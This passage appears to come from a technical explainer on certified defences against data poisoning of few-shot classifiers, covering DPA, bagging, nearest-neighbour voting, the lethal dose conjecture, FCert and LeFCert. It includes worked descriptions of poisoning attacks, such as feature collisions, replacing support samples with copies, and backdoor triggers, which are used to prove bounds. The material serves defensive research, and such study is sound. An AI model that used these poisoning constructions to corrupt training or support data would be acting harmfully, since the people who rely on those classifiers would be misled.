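These figures count insertions and deletions, and replacing a sample is one of each. The altered picture usually has a different hash and may move to another group, so one replacement can change two votes. In the ten-vote example, $r^* = 2$ covers one replacement and $r^* = 1$ covers none, since a single replaced picture could produce a tie that goes to "cat".

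A replacement affects only one group if the altered sample must stay in the original's group. This holds when the attacker can change only labels and the hash uses only the image. The bird club could also ensure this by putting the first photograph of each species in group 1, the second in group 2, and so on, as long as the attacker can't influence the order. If file names set the order, renaming one file might move several photographs to new groups.

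DPA can also protect against backdoors, because the user can compute the certificate for a test input that already contains the trigger. The prediction is then the one that training on clean data would have given for that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger wouldn't also fool a classifier trained on clean data.

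### Votes from random subsamples

Bagging is an older way to combine classifiers. It trains many classifiers, each on $m$ samples drawn at random with replacement from a training set of $n$, and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that the vote comes with a certificate.

For replacements, a short argument leads to their result. Let $p_1$ be the share of all possible subsamples whose classifiers vote for the winning class, and $p_2$ the share that vote for the runner-up. If the attacker replaces T samples, a random subsample avoids all of them with probability $(1-T/n)^m$. The subsamples that avoid them are the same before and after the attack, so neither share can change by more than $1-(1-T/n)^m$. The prediction survives if

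$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{T}{n}\right)^m\right].$$

Jia, Cao and Gong also cover insertions and deletions. They prove that nobody can certify a larger poisoning size without assuming something about how the individual classifiers learn.

Suppose the bird club draws five photographs at a time from its 25, and 80% of the resulting classifiers vote for one species and 10% for the runner-up. The left-hand side is 0.7. The right-hand side is 0.37 for one replacement, 0.68 for two and 0.94 for three, so the certified poisoning size is 2 under a total budget. If the club drew ten photographs at a time instead, the right-hand side would be 0.67 for one replacement and 1.13 for two. The left-hand side can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote could certify only one replacement.

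A large dataset has too many possible subsamples to train a classifier on each one, so Jia, Cao and Gong trained 1,000 classifiers and estimated the two shares from their votes. Because the shares are estimates, a certificate can be wrong, but the chance that the whole test set contained even one wrong certificate was at most 0.1%. If the estimates are too uncertain to identify a winner, the method abstains. DPA has no such uncertainty because it uses every group.

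The bird club could also avoid the uncertainty by computing both shares exactly. There are only 118,755 ways to draw five photographs from 25 if order does not matter and repeats are allowed, and with a frozen encoder and ProtoNet, each classifier requires only a few averages.

Random subsamples have a small advantage over separate groups when the altered samples are a large share of the data. Two replaced photographs out of 25 would affect two of five separate groups, or 40% of the votes, even if each stayed in its original group, but only 34% of random subsamples of five. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods for 200 changed labels in a training set of 60,000, with 50 labels per classifier, and found that random subsamples reduced the affected share only from 16.7% to 15.4%.

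*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several groups according to a fixed pattern.

### Votes from nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour method finds the $k$ training samples closest to the test input and predicts the most common label among them. Each neighbour is a voter, so the method needs no groups. Jia, Liu and colleagues showed that it already has a certificate.

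Replacing one sample changes at most one of the $k$ neighbours. If the attacker moves a neighbour far away, the next closest sample takes its place. If the attacker moves a distant sample close to the test input, it pushes out the farthest neighbour. Let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning class $a$ and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up $b$. Then

$$T^* = \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + \mathbb{1}[a>b]}{2} \right\rceil - 1,$$

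where ties go to the class with the higher number, the opposite of the rule in DPA. Ten neighbours who vote seven to three give a certified poisoning size of 2 if the winner also wins ties and 1 if it does not. These numbers already count replacements, so the user doesn't have to halve them as with DPA. The user also needs a fixed rule for samples at equal distances, so that chance does not decide which of them gets a vote.

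Jia, Liu and colleagues tested a version in which every training sample within a fixed distance of the test input votes. With 1,000 poisoned images in the MNIST training set, they report certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging and 40.8% higher than DPA. Part of this lead came from joint certificates, which the other two methods did not have in the comparison.

These tests used large numbers of voters, with $k$ set to 5,000 in the nearest-neighbour version. In a 5-shot task, the correct class has only five samples, so it can't get more than five votes. The certified poisoning size is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if nearly all the votes go to the correct class. A larger $k$ doesn't help, since the extra voters all come from other classes. Under a per-class budget, an attacker can change several votes for each unit of $T$, which weakens the certificate further.

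### Many votes or enough data for each

With $G$ groups, DPA cannot certify more than $G/2$ insertions or deletions. More groups raise this limit but leave each classifier with less data, so it makes more mistakes and the majority shrinks. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

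| Dataset | Groups | Average samples per group | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
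| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, smaller groups made the vote more robust even though each classifier was wrong about half the time. Their mistakes were spread over nine wrong digits, so the correct digit still had a large lead. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the classifiers needed more data, and smaller groups made both accuracy and robustness worse. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, the vote was right less than half the time even without an attack. Choosing the subsample size in bagging involves the same trade-off.

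The bird club has few options for splitting its photographs. Five groups with one photograph of each species would turn a 5-shot task into five 1-shot tasks, and the winning label could survive at most two changed votes. In the tests by Snell and colleagues, ProtoNet's accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower with one sample per class than with five. Voting might recover some of that loss. Assigning the photographs by hash would be worse, because on average about 86% of the groups would be missing at least one species.

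Good feature vectors make small groups much more useful. Levine and Feizi tested a second version of DPA in which all the classifiers share features learned from the training images without their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, the shared features raised a single classifier's accuracy from 23.2% to 75.8% and the vote's from 44.5% to 89.0%. For half the test images, the vote could withstand 392 changed labels.

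This version protects only against changed labels, since altered images could corrupt the shared features. An encoder trained on other data avoids that problem, provided the attacker can't tamper with it. When Jia, Liu and colleagues switched to CLIP features on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method rose by 43% at 500 poisoned images. Bagging also did much better with features from a pre-trained network.

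In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi told handwritten ones from sevens by first sorting the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each labelled image then cast one vote on which cluster was which digit. Certified accuracy was 95.5% even with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (45.8%) changed. Once the images form two clean clusters, a single label is enough to build a classifier, so almost half the labels can be wrong.

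### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a general link between how much data a task needs and how much poisoning it can withstand. Under this conjecture, if the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean samples to classify a given test input accurately, then no defence with a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned samples. The conjecture does not specify the constant.

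If more than one sample in $n$ is poisoned, a random batch of $n$ will contain at least one poisoned sample on average, so a learner that needs $n$ samples can't count on getting a clean batch.

If the conjecture is right, DPA with the most efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Splitting $N$ samples into groups of $n$ gives $N/n$ classifiers, most of which vote correctly, so the attacker has to change a fixed share of the votes. Finding a learner that needs less data would then be the way to strengthen the defence.

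Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by changing only how DPA's classifiers augment their training images, for example by rotating them or altering their colours. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could use about twice as many groups. DPA could then tolerate attacks roughly twice as large at similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, the classifiers needed a quarter to a third of the data, and DPA could tolerate attacks more than three times as large. These results fit the conjecture but don't prove it, because they don't rule out a much better defence.

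There are proofs for several special cases. The one closest to few-shot classification assumes a perfect encoder, which places each class in its own cluster. The learner then only has to match labels to clusters, which takes a number of samples proportional to the number of classes, C. A C-way K-shot support set has $N = CK$ samples, so the number of poisoned samples it can tolerate is at most proportional to $CK/C = K$. An encoder that needs few examples per class should therefore increase the tolerance, but only up to a limit set by K, the number of samples per class.

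Another proof covers classes that form round, equally spread clouds of points. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from the test input to the nearest and second-nearest class centres. The limit is then proportional to $\Delta K$, where $\Delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $d_2 - d_1$. $\Delta$ is about 0.38 when the difference is one standard deviation of the cloud and 0.87 when it is three. A better encoder raises the limit by increasing the difference, but a test input almost equally close to its two nearest centres will still be easy to attack.

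The conjecture concerns an attack on a single test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) says the conjecture may overestimate the effect of attacking many inputs at once, because one poisoned set might not be able to affect them all.

Learning theorists have already proved a similar result. Suppose an attacker can alter a share $\eta$ of the training data to cause an error on one test input. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is and therefore how much data it needs. If some classifier in the family makes no mistakes on clean data, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to $d\eta$. So as $d$ rises, the learner can tolerate a smaller poisoned share.

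*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this to tasks where even the best classifier makes some mistakes. The best guarantee is then an error of about $\sqrt{d\eta}$ above that classifier's own, which is much worse when $\eta$ is small. Learners can achieve it only by making some choices at random. DPA uses no randomness but can still issue certificates, because the theorem concerns the worst possible task. On such a task the votes may be almost evenly split, and DPA would certify very little.

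The unknown constants in these results matter a great deal with five samples per class, because we mostly want to know whether a classifier can tolerate one altered sample or four. For few-shot tasks, though, a simple attack gives an exact limit. Suppose the attacker replaces two of the five cats with copies of two dogs, and replaces the other three dogs with copies of the three remaining cats. Both classes now contain the same three cats and two dogs. A classifier that knows the classes only from their support samples cannot tell which label means "cat", and any fixed rule for breaking the tie will be wrong for one of the two animals.

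This attack alters five samples in total and at most three in any class. Therefore, no such classifier can certify correct answers for both animals beyond T = 4 under a total budget or T = 2 under a per-class budget, however good the encoder is.

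## How does trimming distances certify a few-shot prediction?

FCert, a defence by Wang and colleagues, scores each class by the distances between its support samples and the test input, ignoring the nearest and farthest samples. An attacker who alters a few samples can change which distances count, but can't push the score past a limit that can be calculated exactly from the clean distances. In a 5-shot task, FCert can prove that a prediction won't change even if an attacker alters up to two samples in every class.

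In Wang and colleagues' experiments, FCert was about as accurate as ordinary few-shot classifiers on clean support sets, and it had higher certified accuracy than three voting methods. Its lead over voting has a simple explanation under the per-class budget, but the lead is less clear under the total budget.

### Scoring a class by its middle distances

ProtoNet is fragile because a single extreme feature vector can move a class average a long way. Statisticians often handle extreme values with a trimmed mean, which is the average left after discarding the largest and smallest values. FCert applies this to distances, as follows:

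1. For each class, compute the distance from the test input's feature vector to the feature vector of each of the K support samples, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
2. Discard the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest.
3. Average the rest to get the score of the class.
4. Predict the class with the lowest score.

If $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$ are the sorted distances for class $c$, the score is

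$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c.$$

The user chooses $K'$, which can be at most $(K-1)/2$ rounded down, so that at least one distance is left. Wang and colleagues use this maximum by default. With five samples per class, $K'$ is 2 and the score is the median distance. With ten, $K'$ is 4 and the score is the average of the two middle distances. With one or two samples per class, $K'$ must be 0 and FCert gives no certificate.

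FCert discards both the smallest and the largest distances because an attacker can add either kind. To get a dog classified as a cat, they can place a cat sample exactly on the test input, which adds a distance of zero to the cat class. They can also replace a dog sample with something very far away, which adds a huge distance to the dog class. Discarding only the largest distances would leave the zero distance in place.

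In the toy example, ProtoNet misclassifies the dog at 1 if the attacker moves one cat by more than 30 units, say from 10 to −21. The same move doesn't change FCert's prediction. The test input's distances to the dogs are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the dog class scores 1. Its distances to the cats are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the cat class scores 7. Moving the last cat to −21 changes its distance from 9 to 22, but FCert discards that distance either way, so the cat class still scores 7.

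Without any trimming, FCert would be close to ProtoNet. Its default measure is the squared Euclidean distance, for which

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|g(x_{test})-g(x_i^c)\|^2 = \|g(x_{test})-e_c\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|g(x_i^c)-e_c\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is ProtoNet's distance to the class average $e_c$. The second measures how spread out the class is, so untrimmed FCert is ProtoNet with a penalty for spread-out classes.

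Trimming discards information. In a 5-shot task, FCert ends up comparing only the middle distance for each class. But Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on clean support sets stayed about the same as they increased $K'$, while certified accuracy rose. Trimming probably has little effect on clean accuracy when the encoder is good, because the encoder puts the test input close to most samples of its own class, and the middle distance is then about as informative as the average.

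They also found that FCert performed similarly with different distance measures. For 5-shot tasks with the default $K'$, Euclidean distance and its square must give the same results, because squaring doesn't change which of two medians is smaller.

### How far an attacker can move a score

Suppose the attacker alters $T$ samples in class $c$, where $T$ is at most $K'$. The other $K-T$ distances do not change. Let $e_i^c$ be the $i$-th smallest distance after the attack.

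Consider the $i+T$ smallest distances before the attack. The attacker has changed at most T of them, so at least $i$ are still there, and none of these is larger than $d_{i+T}^c$. The $i$-th smallest distance after the attack therefore can't be larger than $d_{i+T}^c$ either. Counting from the other end shows that it can't be smaller than $d_{i-T}^c$. Averaging over the positions that FCert keeps gives

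$$\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^c \;\le\; R_p^c \;\le\; \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c,$$

where $R_p^c$ is the score after the attack. Write $\underline{R}^c(T)$ for the lower limit and $\overline{R}^c(T)$ for the upper one.

The score is like a window over the sorted clean distances, which sits in the middle when there is no attack. Altering T samples can slide the window at most T places in either direction. Because T is at most $K'$, the window stays within the list.

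Wang and colleagues give an example with distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and $K' = 1$. The window covers 2, 3 and 4, so the score is 3. An attacker who alters one sample can raise the score to at most 4, by moving the nearest sample from 1 to any distance of 5 or more so that the window covers 3, 4 and 5. Moving it to 500 has no further effect, because FCert discards the largest distance.

If T is larger than $K'$, the attacker can alter more samples than FCert discards at either end. At least one altered distance can then remain after trimming, and unless distances are bounded, the attacker can raise the score without limit.

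Wang and colleagues prove the same limits with a longer proof, an exchange argument. They start from any attack assumed to be the best at raising a score, then replace its choices one at a time until it alters the T nearest samples and moves them all to the largest clean distance. No replacement lowers the score, so the simple attack is at least as good as the one they started from. Lai and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for lowering a score.

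The proof does not depend on why a sample changed, so it also covers honest mistakes, such as a photograph labelled with the wrong species. Wang and colleagues suggest that FCert may also help with support samples that are merely unusual.

### From score limits to a certified poisoning size

Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that FCert predicts from the clean support set. To change the prediction, the attacker has to raise the score of $\hat{y}$, lower the score of a rival class, or both. The prediction is safe if the highest possible score of $\hat{y}$ is below the lowest possible score of every rival.

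Under the per-class budget, the attacker can alter T samples in each class, so the certified poisoning size is the largest T up to $K'$ for which

$$\overline{R}^{\hat{y}}(T) < \underline{R}^{c}(T) \quad \text{for every } c \neq \hat{y}.$$

Under the total budget, the attacker has to divide T alterations between classes. It is best for them to spend everything on $\hat{y}$ and one rival, because altering a third class does nothing to the comparison between those two. The user has to check every way of dividing the budget, so the condition becomes

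$$\overline{R}^{\hat{y}}(a) < \underline{R}^{c}(T-a) \quad \text{for every } c \neq \hat{y} \text{ and every } a = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

For example, take a task with two classes, five samples per class and $K' = 2$. The test input's distances to class A are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances to class B are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. FCert compares the medians, 3 and 5.5, and predicts A. The table shows how far the attacker can move each score.

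| Altered samples in the class | Highest score for A | Lowest score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Under the per-class budget, the attacker can alter the same number of examples in each class, so the user compares scores in the same row. With one alteration in each class, A scores at most 4 and B at least 4.5, so the prediction is safe. With two in each, A can rise to 5 and B can fall to 3.5, so the prediction is no longer safe. The certified poisoning size is therefore 1.

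An attacker who can make two alterations in total has three options. Making both in class A gives scores of 5 for A and 5.5 for B, making one in each class gives 4 and 4.5, and making both in B gives 3 and 3.5. Class A has the lower score in all three cases, so the certified poisoning size is 2, which is the most FCert can certify with $K' = 2$.

The same prediction therefore has a certificate of 1 under a per-class budget and 2 under a total budget. The per-class certificate is smaller, but in a 5-way task it covers up to five altered samples, provided no class contains more than one. The total certificate covers any two altered samples, even if both are in the same class.

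A total certificate of 2 guarantees a per-class certificate of at least 1, however many classes there are. This is because each class's score depends only on its own samples, so only the alterations in $\hat{y}$ and a single rival affect any one comparison.

Wang and colleagues find the certified poisoning size by binary search. This works because both conditions get harder to meet as T grows, so a prediction that fails at one value of T also fails at every larger value. The search starts with the range from 0 to $K'$ and tests the middle value, rounding up. If the condition holds, the search continues from that value upwards, and if it fails, it continues below. In the per-class example, the condition holds at 1 and then fails at 2, so the search returns 1. With 15 samples per class, the search needs three tests, though testing every value would take little longer.

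### The attack that succeeds with one more alteration

Wang and colleagues prove that FCert's certificates are tight, meaning that some attack with poisoning size $T^*+1$ either changes the prediction or produces a tie.

The attack only needs copies of existing samples. The attacker replaces some of the nearer samples in the class that FCert predicts with copies of that class's farthest sample, and some of the farther samples in the rival class with copies of its nearest one. These copies shift the two windows exactly as far as the limits allow.

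In the example above, the per-class certificate is 1, so the attacker needs to alter two samples in each class. In class A, they replace the samples at distances 1 and 2 with copies of the one at 5. The distances become 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the class A score is 5. In class B, they replace the samples at 6.5 and 7.5 with copies of the one at 3.5. The distances become 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the class B score is 3.5, so FCert now predicts B.

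Under the total budget, the certificate is 2, and three alterations are enough to change the prediction. The attacker makes the same two alterations in class A but only one in class B, which lowers B's score to 4.5. This is still below A's score of 5, so FCert again predicts B.

All the copies have correct labels. A user might notice identical pictures, but a slightly cropped copy would probably have almost the same feature vector and be harder to spot.

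For the dog at 4.5 in the toy example, the dog class scores 2.5 and the cat class 3.5, so FCert correctly predicts "dog". If the attacker replaces the cat at 10 with a copy of the cat at 6, the cat class also scores 2.5 and the two classes tie. The certified poisoning size is therefore 0, and the answer after the attack depends on how the user breaks ties. FCert still does slightly better here than ProtoNet, which gave a wrong answer after a single cat was altered, but trimming can't help much when a test input is so close to the boundary. By contrast, the dog at 1 has a certified poisoning size of 2 under both budgets.

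The argument needs an extra step when $T^*$ equals $K'$, because the limits above don't cover $K'+1$ altered samples in one class. If K is odd and $K'$ has its default value, the attacker can put $K'+1$ copies of the test input into a rival class. That class's median distance is then zero, so it wins or ties. If K is even, an untouched sample still contributes to the rival's score, and this attack may fail. The attacker could instead move $K'+1$ samples of the predicted class far from the test input, but only if the encoder and the distance measure allow a large enough distance. Cosine distance, for instance, can't exceed 2, and Lai and colleagues use this cap to derive limits for some cases where T is larger than $K'$.

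Tightness also applies only to FCert's own rule for choosing a class, so another classifier might withstand more alterations. Suppose an encoder separates the classes perfectly, and every support sample within a fixed distance of the test input votes for its own class, as in one of the methods that Jia and colleagues tested. In a 5-shot task, the correct class starts with five votes and the others have none. Each alteration can remove one correct vote or add one wrong vote, so the correct class keeps its majority after any four alterations under the total budget. FCert can certify at most two, because three altered samples in one class control its median. However, the user of the voting method would have to choose a distance that separates the classes cleanly, which is much harder with real pictures. Under the per-class budget, FCert can certify two alterations per class in a 5-shot task,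 and the earlier argument about swapped cats and dogs shows that no classifier of this kind can guarantee more.

### Why voting does worse under a per-class budget

Voting methods count how many voters an attacker can affect. Under a per-class budget, altering one sample in each class can affect every voter.

Suppose the bird club splits its 25 photographs into five groups with one photograph of each species, and each group votes using ProtoNet. The test photograph shows a finch, and the attacker may alter one photograph of each species:

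- In the first group, they replace the finch with a picture of something quite different, so this group votes for another species.
- In the second, they make the robin collide with the test photograph, so this group votes for the robin.
- In the other three, they do the same with the crow, the owl and the gull.

The finch gets no votes. The attacker has altered only a fifth of each class, but every group contains an altered photograph, and one was enough to change each group's vote. DPA, Levine and Feizi's method, can't certify any prediction here. Assigning photographs by hash would not help, since the proof has to allow for the worst arrangement.

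With FCert, four of the five distances are clean for the finch and for every other species. The attacker can shift the window of kept distances by one place in each species' sorted list, so the prediction is safe if the finch's fourth-smallest distance is below every other species' second-smallest. A good encoder can often meet that condition.

The other two voting methods fail in the same setting. If bagging draws five photographs at random from the 25 and five of those 25 are altered, about 67% of the draws contain at least one altered photograph. That is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. With five nearest neighbours, the attacker can place one sample of each wrong species on top of the test photograph. These samples replace four of the five finches among the nearest neighbours, so every species gets one vote.

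How badly voting does depends on the number of classes, C, and the number of groups, K. A per-class budget of T allows $CT$ alterations in total, so the attacker can reach every group once $CT$ is at least K. In all the image tasks that Wang and colleagues used, C was equal to K, so T = 1 was enough. In a 2-way 15-shot task, T = 1 would reach only two of the 15 groups, and a unanimous vote could survive up to T = 3, compared with a maximum of T = 7 for FCert.

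Under a total budget, an altered photograph affects only one group if it stays in its original group, so a unanimous vote of five can survive two alterations. FCert's maximum is also two, so the two methods should perform more similarly. When Lai and colleagues compared them using CLIP under a total budget, DPA came close to FCert on some datasets and occasionally matched or beat it.

### What the experiments measured

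Wang and colleagues compared FCert with ProtoNet, linear probing and the three voting methods on CUB200-2011 (bird photographs), CIFAR-FS (small general images) and tieredImageNet (a larger general collection). They tested both budgets. As in their feature-collision tests, they used two encoders (CLIP and DINOv2) and 20 random tasks per setting. The table shows the three task sizes and the most that a per-class certificate could cover with the default $K'$.

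| Task | Support samples | Test inputs in 20 random tasks | Largest certificate | Altered samples it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 5-shot | 25 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 10-way 10-shot | 100 | 200 | 4 | 40 |
| 15-way 15-shot | 225 | 300 | 7 | 105 |

That makes 36 comparisons on images. Wang and colleagues report that FCert matched the accuracy of ProtoNet and linear probing on clean support sets and consistently outperformed every other method under attack. With 100 test inputs, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the 5-way results are too imprecise to show small differences in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues have published code for running the CLIP experiments under either budget.

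Part of FCert's lead may come from how the voting methods were set up. Each bagging classifier used C samples drawn at random from the whole support set, an average of one per class. In a 5-way 5-shot task, about a third of these draws contain no sample of the correct class, and ProtoNet can't predict a class with no samples. The correct class therefore gets at most about 67% of the votes, even with a perfect encoder, so it couldn't reach the 80% assumed in the bird club's bagging example. By the bagging formula, 67% is enough to certify one alteration under the total budget but not two.

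Drawing exactly one sample from each class would avoid the problem and could raise bagging's limit to two. DPA has the same weakness because it splits samples into groups by hash. None of this would make voting work under the per-class budget, but it makes the comparison under the total budget less convincing.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of FCert that gives more weight to support samples whose feature vectors are similar to the test input's. They used 15-way 15-shot tasks on bird photographs and set $K' = 5$, which leaves five distances to average. The default of 7 would leave only one, so weighting would have no effect. The table gives accuracy under one particular attack with a per-class budget.

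| Altered samples per class | FCert | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| 6 | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Weighting did not help under attack, and it did clearly worse with six altered samples. This is unsurprising, because an attacker who makes a sample collide with the test input also gives that sample a large weight.

FCert's protection ends suddenly. Accuracy dropped by only 4 points when the attacker altered four samples in each class, or 60 out of 225. It nearly halved with six, which is more than FCert discards at either end. With eight, most of each class was altered and FCert got every test input wrong. These are accuracies under a single attack, so they are upper bounds on certified accuracy. With this $K'$, FCert could not have certified any prediction against six altered samples per class.

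For text, Wang and colleagues used 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics, with feature vectors from Google's PaLM-2 service and from OpenAI's. FCert suits this kind of service because it needs only the feature vectors. The attacker was more restricted than in the image experiments, since neither service provides gradients. To corrupt the correct class under the per-class budget, the attacker replaced some of that class's posts with posts on another topic. Wang and colleagues report that FCert again did better than the other methods under both budgets.

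FCert is also fast. The table gives the average time per test input on the bird photographs, in milliseconds.

| Method | CLIP: building | CLIP: predicting | DINOv2: building | DINOv2: predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCert | 7.6 | 0.36 | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| ProtoNet | 8.7 | 0.34 | 7.5 | 0.32 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.9 | 0.39 | 7.3 | 0.41 |
| DPA | 10.1 | 0.41 | 8.1 | 0.34 |
| Linear probing | 112.3 | 0.52 | 99.4 | 0.49 |
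| Bagging | 283.5 | 13.92 | 264.4 | 9.69 |

The differences between the first three rows are too small to matter. Linear probing takes longer because it fits a classifier, and bagging takes longer because it builds 1,000 classifiers. After the encoder runs, FCert only sorts and averages a few distances, so speed is no reason to prefer ProtoNet.

### Comparing a proof with an attack

ProtoNet and linear probing have no certificates, so Wang and colleagues measured their accuracy under the extended feature-collision attack instead. They then compared it with FCert's certified accuracy at the same poisoning size. These are different quantities, but the comparison is sound when it comes out in FCert's favour. If FCert's certified accuracy is above ProtoNet's accuracy under one attack, the bounds described earlier give

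$$\text{FCert's worst case} \;\ge\; \text{FCert's certified accuracy} \;>\; \text{ProtoNet under one attack} \;\ge\; \text{ProtoNet's worst case}.$$

A better attack on ProtoNet could only widen the gap. The comparison is also fair because the feature-collision attack used a new poisoned support set for each test input, as certified accuracy allows.

Wang and colleagues conclude that FCert is "strictly more robust than those methods". This is true of average accuracy on the tasks they tested, allowing for sampling error, but not necessarily of every test input, since ProtoNet may well withstand an attack on some input that FCert cannot certify. If ProtoNet's accuracy under attack had been higher than FCert's certified accuracy, the result would have been inconclusive, because neither number would have been the true worst case.

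Wang and colleagues also tested two other ways of building a classifier on an encoder, one that adds a small two-layer neural network and one that retrains the encoder together with a linear layer. FCert consistently did better than both under a per-class attack. Retraining the encoder sometimes gave low accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on so few samples.

These rival methods were all undefended, so the comparison did not test any empirical defence, such as ProtoNet with an outlier filter or the support-set detector of Tan and colleagues. Such a defence might have higher accuracy against the feature-collision attack than FCert's certified accuracy, particularly if the altered samples are easy to recognise, but that would not show which method has the better worst case. Showing that FCert does would require an attack, probably one designed around the filter, that brings the defended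 classifier's accuracy below FCert's certified accuracy at the same poisoning size.

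## What do class names, small-perturbation limits and shared budgets add to the guarantee?

CLIP can compare a photograph with the words "a photo of a finch" as well as with other photographs. An attacker who alters support samples can't alter those words, so a classifier that also uses class names should be harder to poison. Lai and colleagues used this idea to build LeFCert (Language-empowered Few-shot Certification), a certified defence described in an October 2025 preprint. In their tests on CIFAR-FS with ten samples per class, LeFCert certified the correct answer for 96% of test inputs against an attacker who alters three samples, compared with 72% for FCert.

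That gain comes from the class names, so the support samples may no longer be needed. In a separate test, CLIP classified about 98% of CIFAR-FS test inputs correctly from the class names alone, and poisoning cannot affect a classifier that has no support set.

LeFCert also has three variants. Two cover attackers who alter more samples but change each picture only slightly. The changes these variants allow are far smaller than those in published attacks. The third variant counts how many predictions a single poisoned support set can change, which gives better guarantees for overall accuracy.

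### Adding the class name to the score

FCert scores a class by the middle distances from the test input to its support samples. LeFCert keeps these distances and adds a term for the class name. Let $t_c$ be the text encoder's feature vector for "a photo of a" followed by the name of class $c$, and let $s_c$ be the distance from the test input to $t_c$. Let $q_1^c \le \dots \le q_K^c$ be the sorted distances from the support samples of the class to $t_c$. With $d_i^c$ and $K'$ as before, the score is

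$$R^c = \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c + \lambda\, w_c\, s_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} q_i^c,$$

and LeFCert predicts the class with the lowest score. The user sets $\lambda$, which controls how much the names count overall. The weight $w_c$ is a second trimmed mean, which measures how far the support samples lie from their own class name. With $\lambda = 0$ the text term disappears and LeFCert becomes FCert. By default, LeFCert uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ranges from 0 to 2.

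The attacker can't change $s_c$, but altering a support sample can change both its distance to the test input and its distance to the class name. By the sliding-window argument for FCert, T altered samples can shift each trimmed sum by at most T places. The highest possible score is therefore

$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^c + \frac{\lambda s_c}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} q_i^c,$$

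and replacing $+T$ with $-T$ gives the lowest. The theorem in the preprint sorts the distances from largest to smallest, which would swap the two limits, but its proof uses the order given here. Under a total budget, the user then checks every division of T between the predicted class and one rival, just as with FCert.

These limits are valid but may be loose. The samples nearest to the test input are not always those nearest to the class name, so an attacker with T alterations may be unable to push both sums to their limits at once. LeFCert's certificates may therefore understate the true maximum, whereas FCert's are tight.

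The example below is a 5-shot task with $K' = 2$ and $\lambda = 25$, the value that Lai and colleagues use for images. The distances are invented but roughly the size that CLIP gives, where even a picture and its own class name are usually about 0.7 apart.

| Distances | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Test input to support samples | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 |
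| Support samples to class name | 0.72, 0.73, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 |
| Test input to class name | 0.73 | 0.80 |

FCert compares the medians, 0.30 and 0.40, and predicts A. An attacker who alters two samples of class A can raise its median to 0.40 and produce a tie, so FCert certifies only one alteration.

LeFCert gives A a score of 0.30 + 25 × 0.74 × 0.73 = 13.81 and B a score of 0.40 + 25 × 0.74 × 0.80 = 15.20, and the lower score wins. Two alterations in A raise its score to at most 14.27. Two in B lower its score to at least 14.70. One in each class leaves A at 14.04 or less and B at 14.95 or more. A wins in all three cases, so LeFCert certifies the prediction against two alterations. The text term accounts for about 93% of the original gap between the scores.

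Lai and colleagues intended a class name to count for more when the support samples lie close to it. The weight $w_c$ works this way in their first version of the score, which uses similarities. They then replace similarities with distances, so $w_c$ grows as the samples move away from the name, which is the opposite of what they intended. The term still penalises a class whose samples don't fit its name.

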